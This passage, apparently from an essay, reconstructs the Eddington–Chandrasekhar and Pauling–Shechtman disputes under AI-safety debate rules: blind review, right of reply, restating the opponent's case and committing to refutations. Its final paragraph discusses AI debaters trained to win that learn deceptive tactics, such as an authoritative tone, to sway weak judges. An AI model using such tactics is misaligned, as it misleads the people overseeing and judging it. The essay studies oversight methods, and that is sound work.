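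The pressure rule also has three parts: how an electron's speed depends on its momentum, the exclusion principle, and the number of states available in a given space. Experimenters had tested the first, and Fowler's theory, which Eddington accepted, relies on the second. So Eddington disputes the third, arguing that the walls of an enclosure might affect the number of states. The dispute is now only about whether the pressure at a given density depends on the container.

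A judge can check this by repeating the standing-wave count for a rectangular box with sides $a$, $b$ and $c$. Between walls a distance $a$ apart, the allowed momenta are $h/2a$, $2h/2a$, $3h/2a$ and so on, and a longer side brings them closer together. If the box is many wavelengths wide, the number of waves with momentum below $p_0$ is

$$\frac{4\pi}{3}\,\frac{p_0^3}{h^3}\,abc$$

The count depends on the lengths of the box's sides only through their product, the volume. If you double one side and halve another, the count and the pressure stay the same. Peierls's proof covers containers of any shape.

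The judge could then reject the objection about the walls without understanding Dirac's equation or the theory of stars. This would not establish the mass limit, because Peierls assumed that existing quantum mechanics applied, which Eddington doubted. If Eddington turned to the exclusion principle, as he did in print, he would lose the debate for switching arguments, although he might still be right about stars.

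His own 5/3 rule would need the same treatment. The hidden-flaw problem is serious here because Møller and Chandrasekhar could not follow his reasoning, so they would have had trouble locating the mistake, even though nobody suggests he hid it on purpose. Under the rules of Li and colleagues, they could have objected that his derivation was a long series of steps in which any single error ruins the result. Eddington could have made the same objection to Chandrasekhar's derivation, but that one was short enough to check step by step.

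### Quasicrystals: a reconstruction

In the second reconstruction, Pauling claims in 1985 that Shechtman's grains are twinned cubic crystals with a cell edge of 26.7 ångströms. Both sides accept the published single-crystal photograph but disagree about whether this cell accounts for the positions of its spots. Pauling must say which place in an evenly spaced row each bright spot occupies.

Suppose he puts the first bright spot at the eighth place. The golden ratio then puts the next three at 12.94, 20.94 and 33.89. He assigns them to places 13, 21 and 34, and the misfits are all under half a per cent, too small to settle anything if the measurements are rough. His opponent does better to ask about the 23 other places between the eighth and the thirty-fourth where the cell allows a spot but the photograph shows at most a faint one. For example, he could be asked why there is no bright spot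 at the sixteenth place, exactly twice as far out as the first bright spot.

Pauling replies that waves scattered by different atoms cancel there. That may be true, but a judge can't check it with a ruler. If Pauling gives the position of every atom in the cell, though, a 1985 computer could calculate how bright the sixteenth place should be. The judge then needs only the result, preferably from someone on neither side.

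A claim that the cell explains every spot would be too delicate, because one bad measurement could defeat it. Pauling could instead claim that it explains at least 90 per cent of the spots, and mark each one he says it explains. If he marks them all and the claim is false, more than a tenth of his marks are wrong, and a random sample of 44 spots would include a wrong one about 99 per cent of the time. The judge would not have to check every spot, even with the 1,200 peaks that Moss and his colleagues later measured.

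The judge could reject this cell but not every possible cubic twin, so Pauling could propose a larger cell with smaller misfits. Debate could have refuted his models faster, but crystallographers would still have needed better crystals to rule out the larger cells.

Both reconstructions benefit from hindsight. The decisive question is much easier to pick when you know the answer, and real debaters might have argued about a different one.

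### Hiding names

If the Royal Astronomical Society had circulated both papers without names, McCrea could not have reassured himself that the arguments satisfied Eddington. He would still have sensed that Eddington's conclusion might be right. Pauling also could not have used his member's privilege in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* if names had been hidden.

Hiding names deprives judges of useful information, such as Cahn's name on the 1984 paper. It could also easily have failed to conceal Eddington's identity, since hardly anyone else used his theory and his prose was unmistakable. Even without names, a confident or witty style could still sway judges. With AI debaters, a third model could rewrite both sides in the same flat prose, but it might damage an argument.

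### A guaranteed reply

A right of reply would have helped Chandrasekhar most in Paris, where he already knew Eddington's argument and, as he remembered it, asked to reply. In London he had not seen Eddington's paper, and he and Møller needed months to work out a good answer. Given ten minutes at the end of the meeting, he might only have improvised nervously. For the rule to be useful, each side would have to receive the other's text beforehand.

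Pauling's critics exercised this right, from the replies in *Nature* to the 1989 comment by Bancel and colleagues. Their responses left readers better informed but did not change Pauling's mind.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) mentions a further reason to hear both sides. When people heard only one human adviser, many of their errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence, which an opponent can bring back. But replies take time, a crank can keep demanding them, and a judge who understands neither side may believe whoever spoke last. The paper proposes that a person dealing with a single AI model follow a stricter rule and accept an answer only if it passes checks that a false claim would seldom pass. If a false claim has a one-in-five chance of passing each check and the checks are independent, it has less than a 1 per cent chance of passing three.

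### Restating the opponent's case

Pryce's 1939 summary, which Eddington approved and then attacked, would have been far more useful in January 1935. Debate rules would have required Eddington to state Chandrasekhar's argument to Chandrasekhar's satisfaction before criticising it, and Chandrasekhar could have done the same for him. This could have ended each side's complaints that the other had misunderstood.

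Restating would have changed less in the dispute over quasicrystals, because everyone understood what Pauling was proposing. Asking him to restate the evidence from the electron microscope might still have been revealing. Shechtman came away from his visit believing that Pauling didn't understand the method, and a restatement would have been a fair way to check.

The rule gives each side a veto, so a stubborn debater can refuse to approve any summary. Eddington's change of mind suggests a partial remedy: getting the approval in writing. This is slow for people and can be humiliating. AI debaters can do it in seconds, though one might approve a vague summary so that it can reinterpret it later.

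### Opinions given before discussion

Of the six rules, this one would probably have changed the most in 1935. Rosenfeld privately called Eddington's paper "the wildest nonsense". The mathematician John von Neumann, then visiting Cambridge, also supported Chandrasekhar in private. Peierls later said that every physicist he knew found it obvious that Chandrasekhar was right. If the Society had collected brief written opinions from such people before the meeting and read them out, Eddington's listeners would have known that he was nearly alone.

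But the Society might have asked the wrong people. Bonolis reports that Chandrasekhar believed Fowler had held back his first paper on the limit because neither Fowler nor Milne wanted to accept a maximum mass. A poll of British astrophysicists could have gone against Chandrasekhar even if it had excluded Eddington.

Shechtman would have done even worse. In 1982 most crystallographers would have independently answered "twins", because they had all learned the same rule. Collecting opinions separately prevents people from copying a leader, but it doesn't remove a mistake they all learned as students. Copies of one AI model have this problem in an extreme form. Good experts are also busy, which was the excuse Bohr and Pauli gave.

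### Absurd consequences and faulty steps

Eddington complained both that the formula had an unsound basis and that its consequences were ridiculous. A chairman could have asked him to argue these points separately. His audience at Harvard would then have noticed that he identified no faulty step.

Keeping them apart also makes it possible to investigate the absurdity. In the spring of 1935 von Neumann suggested to Chandrasekhar that if Eddington disliked stars shrinking until light could not escape, they should work out what general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, predicted. They started the work but dropped it. In 1964 Chandrasekhar studied how such stars pulsate under general relativity and found that a white dwarf becomes unstable slightly before it reaches the mass limit. He thought Eddington could have done this in the 1930s and predicted black holes.

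Under debate rules, a crystallographer who called Shechtman's result impossible would have had to explain why the structure of an ordered solid must repeat, and nobody had shown that it must.

People could go too far and dismiss every objection that doesn't identify a mistake. By that standard, they would have dismissed the physicists who rightly doubted OPERA's report of faster-than-light neutrinos before anyone found the faulty cable connection.

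### Naming a refutation in advance

A small experiment by Irving and colleagues supports this rule. Two AI debaters saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing pixels to an AI judge, six in all. One argued for the right digit, and the other tried to mislead the judge. The honest debater won 74.4 per cent of the time when the liar could win with any wrong answer from the judge, and 88.9 per cent when the liar had to name a false digit at the start and stick to it.

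Pauling benefited from the lack of such a rule. If he had said in 1985 what would refute his 26.7-ångström cell, its replacement in 1987 would have counted publicly as a defeat. But people also revise good theories. Chandrasekhar revised his limit, and a strict judge would have ruled against him too. A fairer rule would hold each side to the point in dispute, which was the exponent for Chandrasekhar and the repeating cell for Pauling. Pauling would also have had to accept a maximum cell size, or he could have enlarged the cell indefinitely.

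In 1935 the rule could even have done harm. The natural test was the gravitational redshift of Sirius B. Adams's measurement of it was badly wrong, but nobody knew that yet, and his figure fit Eddington's theory better than Chandrasekhar's.

### What the rules could not supply

Irving and colleagues point out that two debaters can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if nobody shows the coin. In 1935 nobody could show a judge how matter behaves at two tonnes per cubic centimetre, so even a good debate could have given Chandrasekhar only a provisional win. Irving and colleagues recommend rewarding a debater who admits ignorance and can defend the admission, but warn that debate becomes useless if a debater can always win by arguing that nobody can know.

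Sometimes the judge can't check even the last step. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute that ends in a short inference using mathematical terms the judge doesn't know. The judge may still be able to check its logical form, as with a syllogism about imaginary animals. Irving and colleagues expect readers to feel uneasy about this, and they don't know how well real people would do it. Pauling's sixteenth spot raises a similar worry, because most judges would have to trust whoever ran the calculation.

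Unlike Eddington, who had a chair at Cambridge and a life's work that depended on the exponent 5/3, AI debaters have no career or past work to protect. But if training rewards them for winning, they will learn whatever tactics win. Irving and colleagues admit that training an AI system to be as convincing as possible sounds like training it to deceive, and they rely on the opponent to expose any deception. The opponent can refute a false statement, but an authoritative tone is harder to counter, because pointing it out helps only if the judge then discounts it. Debaters don't need a reputation to benefit from such a tone, since the critics that won over a weak judge with harsh, emphatic language had none.
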